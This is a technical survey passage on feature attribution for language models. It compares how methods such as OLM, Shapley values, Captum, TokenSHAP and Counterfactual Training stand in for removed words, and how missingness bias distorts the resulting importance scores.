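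**Sampling half a sentence properly requires a model that can predict any set of missing words from any set of remaining ones.** *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle for conditional Shapley values in general. BERT doesn't meet this requirement well. It learned from texts with few gaps, and nothing in its training ensures that filling the gaps in a different order gives the same joint probabilities. In *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language* (2026), two models built to fill arbitrary gaps scored about 16 on an infilling measure where lower is better, while a BERT-style model scored 42.

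Models that only predict the next word can't fill gaps without special training, according to *Insertion Language Models* (2025). Someone could instruct a chat model to fill the gaps, but it may not produce each answer with the probability that the conditional distribution assigns to it. Diffusion models such as Steerling-8B are better suited because they learn from texts with any share of the tokens masked.

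Even so, fluent results aren't guaranteed. *Insertion Language Models* removed the middle sentence from short stories and tested two models on filling the gap, a masked diffusion model and one that inserts words at any position. A separate language model assigned the completed stories a lower probability than the stories with the sentence left out, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

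### Why predictable words score near zero

Even a perfect second model would leave one property of these scores in place. Let p be the probability of the original word given its context, and let A be the mean output over all the other candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The mean over all candidates is then pf(x) + (1 − p)A, and the change in probability is

$$f(x) - \big[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,A\big] = (1-p)\,\big(f(x) - A\big)$$

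Both f(x) and A lie between 0 and 1, so the score can't exceed 1 − p in either direction. This limit is why "not" scored only 0.07 with conditional draws in the earlier "not bad" example.

Pham and colleagues report BERT's probabilities for two real examples. One is a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". The other is a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", which a classifier has to compare with a sentence about people preparing cars for racing.

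| Word | BERT's probability | Largest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| stepping | 0.9793 | 0.0207 |
| stone | 0.9760 | 0.0240 |
| hot | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| air | 0.9877 | 0.0123 |
| balloons | 0.9628 | 0.0372 |

If the classifier's output were 1 with "stepping" in the review and 0 with any other word there, "stepping" would still score only 0.021. A word with a probability of 0.05 that changes the output by 0.1 would score 0.095, more than four times as much. In about 97% of runs, all 100 of OLM's draws from BERT would be "hot", and the score would be exactly zero.

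Words this predictable are common. When Pham and colleagues masked one word at a time, BERT's top prediction was the original word 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in much longer reading-comprehension texts. Its average probability for these correct predictions was between 0.81 and 0.86. They derive a ceiling of 0.19 from this, but that is one minus an average, so the limit is higher for some words and far lower for others. The same formula holds for independent draws if p is the word's frequency in the corpus, but the limit hardly matters there because even the most common English words make up only a few per cent of a text.

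The limit applies to differences in probability, not to the log-odds scores that input marginalization reports. For a word with p = 0.979 and A = 0, the log-odds score is at most 0.28 if the original output is 0.9, but can reach 4.5 if the output is 0.999. A predictable word can therefore still score high when the classifier is extremely confident, although "hot" could reach only 0.38 at an output of 0.999.

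### A fault or the right answer

Whether the low scores are a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. They will mislead someone who wants to know which words the classifier used, because a low score can mean either that the classifier ignored "stepping" or that BERT could guess it. Pham and colleagues call this a theoretical flaw, and Rozenfeld (2024) rejects conditional draws altogether on causal grounds in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*.

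Harbecke defends the low scores. He argues that OLM removes the information a word provides rather than the word itself, and that the score measures what the word adds to the rest of the text. A word that the context already makes almost certain adds almost nothing. A reader who sees "prepare ___ air balloons for takeoff" learns very little from being told that the missing word is "hot", so a score near zero is correct.

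This reading holds only if the classifier can infer from the context what BERT can, and it may be unable to. A classifier that only counts words can't infer "hot" from "air balloons", so "hot" may give it information that the score leaves out.

The scores also can't be added up to judge a phrase. "Hot", "air" and "balloons" each score close to zero because the other two words make each one easy to predict, yet together they may be the reason the sentences about balloons and cars contradict each other. Removing the whole phrase would show this, since many other phrases fit in "prepare ___ for takeoff". Pham and colleagues suggest using input marginalization on phrases for a similar reason. Shapley values also help, because they also measure the effect of "hot" when "air" and "balloons" are absent.

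Leaving the original word out of the average works less well. The score becomes f(x) − A, without the factor of 1 − p. But for "hot", A would be an average over words with a combined probability of 0.0003, such as "compressed", and the altered texts would again be implausible, as Pham and colleagues point out. The value for the absent word would also depend on what that word was, which violates one of Covert and colleagues' two requirements for removing a feature.

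### Errors and preferences of the second model

The distribution of missing words is unknown, so a second model has to approximate it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem for tabular data. The scores therefore change with the second model, even if the classifier stays the same. Kim and colleagues explained one classifier using ordinary BERT and then a copy fine-tuned on film reviews. With the fine-tuned copy, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider the new scores more reasonable, since neither word expresses an opinion. A likely cause is that the fine-tuned copy predicts "film" more easily in a review, which lowers the word's score whether or not the classifier relies on it.

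BERT also tends to produce grammatical text, which matters when the classifier judges grammaticality. Among CoLA sentences that a classifier had labelled correctly and with high confidence, Harbecke found that the highest-scoring word averaged 0.89 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.17 in grammatical ones. BERT's replacements repair errors, such as by changing "John paid me against the book" to "John pushed me against the book", but rarely introduce them. Low scores in a grammatical sentence therefore don't show that the classifier ignored its words.

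Filling the gap with exactly one token also restricts the replacements. It rules out phrases and words longer than one token, which may fit better, and the remaining words can narrow the options further. For instance, if a verb is missing but its preposition is still there, BERT can only fill the gap with verbs that take the same preposition.

A replacement that fits the sentence may preserve the meaning the method is supposed to remove. Chen, Jiang and Tu trained classifiers to give higher attribution scores to words people had marked as important. With one training example per class, a classifier of user requests reached 70.6% accuracy when the replacements came from BERT and 73.3% when they were random words. The researchers suggest that BERT's replacements often left the request's meaning intact. Their experiment measured accuracy after training, not the quality of explanations, and BERT's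 replacements did better in some other tests. Still, the result is a reason to read a sample of the replacements before trusting the scores.

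## Handling absent words in prompts to generative models

Generative models such as GPT predict each token only from the tokens before it. Several substitutes for missing words that work for BERT-type classifiers don't work for these models. Generative models also produce whole answers instead of labels, so anyone computing attribution scores has to decide which number to explain before removing any words.

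### Fewer substitutes to choose from

Most left-to-right models have no mask token, and many have no separate padding token. Programs that need to pad a batch commonly reuse the end-of-text symbol and hide it with the attention mask. This symbol is unlikely to be neutral if an attribution method leaves it visible in the middle of a prompt. In pretraining, it separates unrelated documents, so the model may treat the words before it as irrelevant to the words after it. Replacing "Palm" with this symbol in "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL" could make the model ignore "Dave lives in" when it processes the rest of the prompt, and the method would credit "Palm" with the influence of those words too.

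Some researchers use fillers with generative models anyway. In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) replace absent prompt tokens with padding. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and claims that this removes the word's meaning without creating out-of-distribution artefacts. That claim needs testing on each model, because it is open to Madsen and colleagues' objection that next-token models never learned a symbol for missing text.

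Users who reach a model through an API can usually send only text, so they can't use zero vectors, mean embeddings, Integrated Gradients or changes to the attention mask. They can still delete a word, replace it with a written placeholder such as "___", or replace it with another word.

Users who run the model themselves can also hide words from attention. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this because deleting a token would shift the later ones and require tokenising the text again. The tokenizer may then split the shortened text at different places, which changes tokens that the method meant to keep.

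### Choosing the output to explain

For a generated answer, the most direct choice is the log-probability of that exact answer. Write y₁, …, y_T for its tokens and x_S for the prompt with only the words in S present. Then

$$v(S) = \log p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The program feeds the altered prompt and the original answer to the model and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, without generating a new answer. A word with a score of 1 makes the answer e (about 2.7) times as probable.

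The earlier words of the answer stay visible during this calculation, and they can reveal what the method removed from the prompt. Suppose the answer is "He enjoys Florida's golf courses". The word "golf" may be likely after "Florida's" even if the prompt no longer names the state. The state then gets credit mainly for the word "Florida's".

This calculation requires log-probabilities, which some providers withhold. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude returned none, while GPT-4 and Gemini returned only those of the likeliest tokens. The alternative is to generate a new answer for every altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original:

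$$v(S) = \text{similarity}\big(r(S),\, r(N)\big)$$

Here r(S) is the answer to the altered prompt and r(N) is the answer to the full one. This works with any model, but the scores have a different meaning. A positive score indicates that a word helped keep the answer the same, but doesn't show which statement in the answer it supported. The scores also depend on the similarity measure. A measure that counts shared words can rate "He should see a doctor" and "He should not see a doctor" as very similar.

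Even scoring the same generated token on a different scale can change how the prompt words rank. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open left-to-right model, using 120 factual questions. He scored prompt tokens against each generated token's probability, its log-probability and its logit, the raw number from which the model computes the probability. The rank correlations between the three sets of scores were only 0.47 to 0.62.

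### Which tokens can receive credit

When a model predicts the fourth word of an answer, its input includes the first three. An attribution method can score those three words as well as the prompt. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" comes from needs the score of "black".

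Nguyen proposes that every set of scores come with a "contract" that specifies the number being explained, what stays fixed, which part of the output the scores concern, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. In his experiment, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, measured by absolute size. The question received 25%, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Much of that 36% went to the symbol that marks the beginning of the text, which attracts attention in many models without carrying content.

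A reader might mistakenly conclude that the question hardly mattered because it received little credit, an error Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. In his example, a developer wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact. High scores for the summary's earlier words can make the source document seem to have played no part, although those words may themselves have come from it.

The remedy is to keep the earlier words of the answer in place and score only the prompt. When Nguyen did this, nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. The formatting tokens should normally stay too, since removing them changes the kind of input the model receives as well as its content. All of these results come from short answers and one attribution method, so the percentages may not hold for long documents.

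The same paper found a problem with Integrated Gradients itself. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. As the input moves from the zero baseline to the real embeddings, the model switches experts, and the output jumps in ways that gradients don't capture. The gap between the sum of the scores and the correct total was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Adding steps therefore doesn't reliably correct the sum on such a model, although it does on simpler networks. With 200 steps, keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

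### What current tools do

Captum lets users choose what replaces the absent words. The main example in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Users mark the parts to score and supply a replacement for each, such as "Sarah" for "Dave", or a list or function from which Captum draws replacements. If the user specifies an answer, Captum explains that answer's summed log-probability. The paper warns that deletion and padding can produce text outside the natural distribution and recommends replacements that fit the context.

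**TokenSHAP** (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes absent tokens and joins the rest. It generates an answer to each shortened prompt and compares it with the original answer using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. The published algorithm scores a token by subtracting the average similarity for sampled prompts without it from the average for those with it. This score isn't quite a Shapley value. If the program samples prompts evenly, most of them keep about half the tokens, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to each number of kept tokens.

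In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) also omit absent features, and they use an empty string as the reference point for a prompt without features. They note that an empty string is still a valid input to a language model. The reply to it may be arbitrary, though. A chat model might respond with a greeting, and the sum of the Shapley values would then depend on how much the original answer resembles that greeting.

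**TabSHAP** explains models that classify rows of a table written out as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TABSHAP*, omit a whole field at a time and insert no placeholder. Deleting single tokens could turn "Age: 50" into "Age: 0", a false statement that the model might act on. They compare the class probabilities before and after removal with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2:

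$$v(S) = 1 - \frac{\text{JSD}(P_N,\, P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

P_N and P_S are the class probabilities for the full row and the shortened row. The estimator follows TokenSHAP's, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe it as a proxy for the Shapley value. The method then subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to add up to 1. The lowest-ranked field therefore always gets zero, even if the model relies on it.

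**FeatureSHAP**, described in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), is for programming tasks. It uses a language model to divide a written request into requirements, and a parser to divide source code into statements. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues delete parts to simulate their absence and measure the similarity of the outputs with CodeBLEU for code and BERTScore for prose. They acknowledge that deletion can produce partly out-of-distribution inputs, but they keep it for consistency with the Shapley formulation. However, the Shapley formula works with any substitute that gives each subset a value, and their framework allows alterations other than deletion.

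Context attribution is the task of identifying which parts of a supplied document led to an answer. ContextCite (2024) deletes random subsets of the document's sentences and fits a linear model to the answer's probability, much as LIME does. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents a successor, AT2, which hides the tokens from attention instead. One of the paper's examples is a football report in which "They soon replied" follows a sentence about the Chargers. Deleting the sentence about the Chargers leaves fluent text, but "they" could then mean either team.

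| Tool | Unit that gets a score | Substitute | Output explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | chosen by the user | text supplied by the user or drawn | log-probability of an answer |
| TextGenSHAP | document, sentence or word | padding token | probabilities of generated answers |
| TokenSHAP | token or longer string | deletion | TF-IDF similarity of answers |
| llmSHAP | chosen by the user | deletion | similarity of answers |
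| TabSHAP | table field | deletion | similarity of class probabilities |
| FeatureSHAP | requirement or code block | deletion | similarity of code or prose |
| ContextCite | sentence | deletion | probability of an answer |
| AT2 | token or sentence | hiding from attention | probability of an answer |

Deletion is the most common choice, probably because it works through any API and needs no second model. It also suits lists of symptoms and table fields, where a shorter list is still a normal input, better than it suits single words in a sentence.

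### One prompt with different substitutes

Suppose someone wants to know how much "Palm Coast" contributed to the answer "playing golf". The table shows the beginning of the prompt the model receives.

| Substitute | Text | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Dave lives in , FL | the city with a broken phrase |
| Written placeholder | Dave lives in ___, FL | the city with a blank |
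| Randomly drawn city | Dave lives in Seattle, FL | the city with one that contradicts the state |
| City drawn to fit the state | Dave lives in Orlando, FL | the city with other cities in Florida |
| City and state drawn together | Dave lives in Seattle, WA | the whole location with other locations |

A placeholder preserves the sentence's structure, but an instruction-following model may try to fill in the blank. It could reply with the name of a city instead of Dave's interests. The log-probability of "playing golf" would then fall for reasons unrelated to Palm Coast.

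Captum's first code example would produce a contradictory prompt, in which the city and state don't match. It lists "Seattle" as the replacement for the city and "WA" for the state, but its method replaces one item at a time. Mindful Modeler notes that replacing place names with other place names avoids implausible sentences but changes the interpretation.

A replacement also adds information. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared removing private details from prompts with replacing them with invented ones. Replacement did more damage than removal when the model needed correct facts, because the model could base its answer on the wrong illness. Replacement did less damage when the user wanted an empathetic reply or a worked calculation. The study concerns privacy, but attribution methods have the same problem. When such a method replaces a symptom,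 part of the change in the answer may come from the new symptom.

### Grouping words that belong together

"Palm Coast" is several tokens, and "FL" repeats part of the information. Scoring these pieces separately leads to two problems, which an example with invented log-probabilities for "playing golf" can show:

| Location words present | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| neither | −6.0 |
| city only | −3.4 |
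| state only | −3.6 |
| both | −3.0 |

Leave-one-out gives the city a score of 0.6 and the state 0.4, because each makes up for most of the other's absence. Removing both lowers the log-probability by 3.0. The separate scores add up to only a third of this, so the location looks much less important than it is.

Shapley values avoid this problem, giving the city 1.6 and the state 1.4, which add up to 3.0. But calculating them with replacement words requires running contradictory prompts such as "Seattle, FL". Suppose the contradiction lowers the value for "state only" from −3.6 to −5.0. The Shapley value of the city then rises to 2.3 and that of the state falls to 0.7, although the model's response to the real location is the same. The leave-one-out score for the city changes even more, from 0.6 to 2.0.

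Replacing the city and the state as one unit solves both problems. The prompt then contains either "Palm Coast, FL" or another real location, and the pair gets a single score. Miglani and colleagues recommend grouping the city with the state, and the name with the pronoun, for this reason. Without the second grouping, "Dave" can become "Sarah" while "His" stays in the prompt.

They didn't follow this advice when calculating their published scores. For golf, the city scores 1.08 and the state 0.61, so the calculation must have combined Palm Coast with replacement states. If the scores are differences in log-probability, as the tool's description implies, the city nearly triples the probability of golf, but some of that increase could come from the mismatch between city and state.

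A score for a group does not show which member of the group mattered. A user who suspects that the model responds to "FL" alone can hold the city fixed and test other states, but should then read the result as the effect of a contradictory address. Someone studying gender bias may need separate scores for the name and the pronoun.

Larger units also reduce the computation needed for long prompts. In an example from Vitale and colleagues, grouping a 200-token prompt into eight features reduces the number of subsets from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. Enouen and colleagues score whole documents first, then the sentences in high-scoring documents, and finally the words in high-scoring sentences. This avoids many model runs but can miss a word whose document scored low because another document repeated the same fact.

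Miglani and colleagues used even larger units. They gave a model four labelled sample reviews and asked it to classify an enthusiastic review. They treated each sample as one feature and used a prompt without samples as the baseline. All four samples lowered the model's confidence in "Positive", and the one that lowered it most was a glowing review labelled "Positive". Because the baseline has no samples, these scores combine the effect of a sample's content with the effect of having samples in the prompt. Replacing each sample with another one would separate the two effects.

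### Random replacements and random answers

Scores for generative models can vary between runs because the program may draw different replacement words and the model may give different answers to the same prompt. Most chat models choose each token at random according to their predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choices vary.

The tools have different sources of noise. TokenSHAP deletes words, so it has no replacement noise, but it generates new answers, which adds generation noise. Captum with randomly drawn names and a fixed answer has only replacement noise. TabSHAP has neither kind, because it deletes fields and reads the class probabilities directly. Results from TokenSHAP and TabSHAP still vary with the subsets they sample.

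If a program draws m replacements and generates k answers for each, the variance of the average similarity is

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{mk}$$

σ_R is the standard deviation caused by the replacements, and σ_G the one caused by random generation. More answers per replacement reduce only the second term. With σ_R = 0.2, σ_G = 0.1 and 100 runs, drawing 100 replacements with one answer each gives a standard error of 0.022, while 10 replacements with 10 answers each give 0.064. It's therefore better to spend the runs on new replacements. Repeating a few altered prompts is still worthwhile, since it shows how large σ_G is.

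### Which Shapley properties survive

Naudot and colleagues examined how random answers affect three properties of the Shapley value. Efficiency means that the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅). The null-player property, also called the Dummy axiom, gives a score of zero to features that have no effect. Symmetry means that two features with the same effect in every subset get the same score.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
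|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer each time | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

The formula uses each subset's value several times, adding it in one feature's score and subtracting it in another's. These terms cancel in the sum of the scores if the value is always the same. If the program generates a new answer each time, they don't cancel exactly, and the sum is off. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the efficiency property and reduces the calls for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. The sliding window needs even fewer calls because it computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring features and keeps all the others in the prompt.

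**The "yes" entries are weaker guarantees than they seem.** Symmetry and the null-player property hold only if the observed outputs are equal, as Naudot and colleagues acknowledge. When answers are random, the outputs are rarely equal, even for a word the model ignores. Suppose the name has no effect on the answer, and the average similarity is 0.40 without the city and 0.80 with it. With one stored answer per subset, the measured similarities might be 0.40 for neither word, 0.44 for the name alone, 0.78 for the city alone and 0.84 for both. The name then scores 0.05 and the city 0.39. These scores add up to exactly 0.44, the difference between 0.84 and 0.40, but the name's 0.05 is entirely noise.

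Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make a model look less random than it is, and note that averaging several answers doesn't restore efficiency if the program draws new ones for each use. A program can combine the two techniques by averaging several answers for each subset once, then storing and reusing the averages. The scores then add up and contain less noise.

The tests used GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2, with lists of symptoms as prompts. The version with stored answers matched the standard one most consistently as the number of symptoms varied, while leave-one-out fluctuated. But the standard version generated new answers for every calculation, so its scores, which served as the reference, were noisy too.

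Scoring a fixed answer avoids generation noise, even if the model originally produced that answer at random. To test explanations of whole answers, Nguyen likewise recommends altering the prompt and scoring the original answer again, because a new answer would belong to a different question. The scores explain only that answer, and another answer to the same prompt could have different causes.

### A direct comparison on recent models

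There is little evidence from 2026 on how substitutes compare in generative models. In an appendix to *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) made one direct comparison, using models that answer questions about text, images, audio and video. They hid parts of the input and measured how much the log-probability of the original answer fell per token.

Replacing every token of a random text passage with the same mean embedding lowered the average log-probability of the answer tokens by 1.70, whichever passage was replaced. This is equivalent to dividing each answer token's probability by about 5.5 on average. Replacing the passage with the same number of blank tokens lowered the log-probability by only 0.03. Yan and colleagues conclude that the mean embedding measures the damage done by the replacement, not the role of the passage. The blank tokens did remove information, since using them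 to hide the highest-ranked passage or image lowered the log-probability by 0.31 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For audio and video, the mean embedding and an empty placeholder gave similar results.

This is strong evidence against filling whole passages with a mean embedding, but it covers only two substitutes and open models of moderate size. It doesn't compare blanks with deletion, hiding words from attention, or sampled text, which are the options most users of current tools must choose between.

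## Checking and correcting the model's response to altered text

With any substitute, part of the change in output may be an effect of the substitute itself, not of losing the word. A developer can measure this effect with a few hundred labelled texts before computing any attribution scores. If it is large, the developer can choose another substitute, retrain the model on altered text, or correct the model's outputs.

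### Text made only of substitutes

The quickest check is to replace every word in a review and look at the model's output. With no information about the review, the best prediction is how common each label is. If 60% of reviews are positive, the model should give "positive" a probability of 0.6. The neutral value of 0.5 mentioned earlier is right only when both labels are equally common.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, derive what happens otherwise. They define the predictive power of a set of features S as the fall in the model's average error when it sees S instead of substitutes alone. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Then

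$$\text{power}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset\big) + I(f_S, Y) - \text{CE}(f_S)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label frequencies and the output on the empty text, which measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. If the model outputs 0.9 on the empty text instead of 0.6, this term is 0.31, and it makes any words the model is given look more informative than they are. The middle term is the information that the output carries about the label Y. The last term is the calibration error, which is zero if the model is right on 70% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.7, and likewise for every other probability.

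A simpler version of the same check uses accuracy. Always choosing the most common label would be right for 60% of the reviews, so a model that receives only fillers should do no worse. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found that RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning fell below this level when the mask token replaced every word. The filler pushed those classifiers toward a less common label.

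Replacement words drawn jointly from a corpus pass the check almost automatically, because the "empty" text is a real text and the average output is the corpus average. Problems appear only when a text mixes original and replacement words.

### Accuracy and predicted labels as words disappear

The next check replaces a random 10% of the words in each text, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and plots the model's accuracy and the share of texts that get each label against this percentage. Accuracy should fall, since the texts contain less information. A large shift in the labels is more suspicious, because random replacement removes words from positive and negative reviews alike and so should not make the model label most of them negative.

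In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for such shifts. When they blacked out random squares in photographs, the predictions of the image classifier ResNet-50 drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares more than the original picture. The predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first.

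A vision transformer largely avoided the problem when the researchers dropped the tokens for the missing squares. The remaining tokens kept their positions, so the closest equivalent for text is hiding words from attention. Shortening a sentence can also mislead a model, although Jain and colleagues treat text as the easy case because words can be removed.

Missingness bias is usually computed from predicted labels. Let p_k be the share of unaltered texts that the model assigns to label k, and q_k the share after replacement. Then

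$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Suppose the model calls 60% of the original reviews positive, but only 20% once padding has replaced half of their words. The bias is

$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} = -0.220 + 0.555 = 0.335$$

If the positive share had fallen only to 50%, the bias would be 0.020. With two labels and 200 texts, chance alone produces a value of about 0.0025, so a value that small is weak evidence of bias.

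Bias can be zero even when a model has a serious fault, such as assigning labels at random in the original proportions, so accuracy belongs in the same plot.

The bias measure can also be high for a model that behaves perfectly. If 80% of the words are gone and the rest don't indicate the reviewer's opinion, the model should output a probability of about 0.6 for every review. It then labels every review positive, which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, even though the average probability is still 0.6. Comparing average probabilities before and after replacement avoids this error and is the better measure when many words are missing.

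### Five substitutes compared

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways to remove words: hiding them from attention, replacing them with the mask token, deleting them, replacing them with the zero vector, and averaging over words drawn from a masked language model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on 10,000 examples each from SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (film reviews), and repeated the training with ten random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell, assuming that a smaller fall means more familiar input.

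The mask token and hiding words from attention did best. The table shows the largest lead the better of these two had over the third-best substitute, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.61 | 5.48 |
| SST-2 | 2.42 | 4.72 |

With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Drawn replacement words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best substitute, although they were meant to make the text most natural.

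One possible reason is that the words drawn as replacements also provide evidence for a label. If 80% of a 20-word review is missing, BERT fills in 16 words, and the result may be an ordinary negative review. A classifier that labels it negative is correct about the new text, but the test counts an error if the original was positive. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish altered text that the model misclassifies from normal text with a different meaning.

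This can't be the whole explanation, because averaging should cancel the contrary evidence. If the replacements came from the true distribution and the classifier's probabilities were correct, the average over many completions would be the probability of the label given the remaining words, and no other substitute could give higher accuracy. The experiment must have departed from this ideal, and two details of the method may explain how.

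Hase and colleagues' published formula samples completions from the second model and also weights each one by its probability, which counts the probability twice. If their code followed the formula, a single completion would often have determined the result by itself. That would fit their surprising finding that 10 samples did slightly better than 25, 50 or 100.

The comparison also gave the other four substitutes an advantage. For each text, the researchers made ten copies with different random words missing and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. For drawn words, they used only one set of missing words per text because of the computation required. With half the words missing from each copy, a given word has about a 0.1% chance of being missing from all ten, so the vote uses nearly the whole text. If each copy had an independent 70% chance of getting the right label, a vote between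 two labels would be right about 90% of the time. Copies of one text aren't independent, so the real gain was smaller, but it could account for much of the 10-point difference.

The experiment is therefore good evidence about the four fixed substitutes, which all had the same vote, but it doesn't show that randomly drawn words are less familiar to a classifier than a mask token.

### Scores that depend on the random seed

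Researchers often object to unfamiliar input because nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was removed or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak. They argue that for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the change in output. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. If the score reflects something else, the explanation is "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

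Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model that learns to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a rating, the method replaces the word with the mask token, so the word's score is f(word) − f(mask). The dictionary contains no mask token, so the training data can't determine f(mask), which depends instead on the starting weights, the training settings and what they call the model prior. Suppose two models trained with different seeds both learn to rate "superb" 0.90, but one rates the mask token 0.50 and the other rates it 0.95. The word's score is then 0.40 in the first model and −0.05 in the second.

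The effect is probably smaller for BERT's mask token than for visible padding. A developer can measure it by fine-tuning the same model with several seeds and comparing the attribution scores. If the models agree on complete texts but their scores for the same word differ widely, the scores are weak evidence about the data. The scores may also differ because the models rely on different words, so it helps to compare the models' outputs on filler-only text.

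### Training on partly emptied texts

Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training, which adds a copy of every text to its training batch, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and the same label. They tested it with BERT on SNLI for all the substitutes except drawn words, which required too much computation. Accuracy on altered text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the substitutes nearly disappeared. The only statistically significant difference they report is that, with 80% of the tokens removed, hiding words from attention scored 2.23 points higher than using the zero vector.

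The price was a small loss of accuracy on complete texts:

| Data | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84% | 85.08% |
| BoolQ | 74.16% | 73.76% |
| FEVER | 89.66% | 89.72% |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81% | 57.35% |
| SST-2 | 92.89% | 92.43% |
| MultiRC | 68.96% | 67.76% |

The average loss is 0.7 points.

Removing "not" from "the plot is not bad" makes the review seem negative, but the model is still trained with the original positive label. Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label because the model can detect that something is missing. Its best response is then to weigh the remaining evidence and allow for what the hidden words might have been. This defence works for the mask token but not for deletion, since "the plot is bad" could be a shortened positive review or a complete negative one.

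Training of this kind also changes what the scores measure. If 70% of the training texts with the same remaining words are positive, the model minimises its error by returning 0.7. This is a conditional mean, so the scores move towards those from conditional draws, even though no second model supplies replacement words. Words that are predictable from the rest of the text then tend to score low. This matters to anyone who chose the mask token to find out which words the classifier responds to.

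Madsen, Reddy and Chandar extended the idea to any share of missing words. They left half of each training batch complete and masked each text in the other half at its own rate between 0% and 100%. They tested RoBERTa in two sizes on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. Some runs of the larger model were unstable on two artificial question-answering tasks. Masking every training text reduced performance.

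On fully masked text, the new models were as accurate as always guessing the most common label, while models with ordinary fine-tuning fell short of that. The researchers also examined the models' internal vectors with MaSF, a statistical test that compares each altered text with masked texts from a validation set. They masked the words that attribution methods had ranked highest, since these texts might differ from randomly masked ones. Only models trained with the new method passed consistently. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the input is familiar to the model, because it means only that the test detected no difference.

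In the same study, leave-one-out with the mask token was better than Integrated Gradients at identifying words whose removal hurt performance. On SST-2, the area between its performance curve and that of random masking was 51.6%, compared with 31.8% for the signed version of Integrated Gradients. But the test also masks words, which favours a method that computes its scores in the same way.

The method relies on a mask token used in the model's pretraining. For left-to-right models, Madsen and colleagues suggest adding such a token in further training, or telling an instruction-following model that the text may contain redactions. They did not test either approach in this study.

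### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Retraining is expensive for a large model and impossible for one that belongs to somebody else. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model alone and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the list of logits z that the model returns for its possible answers and computes

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

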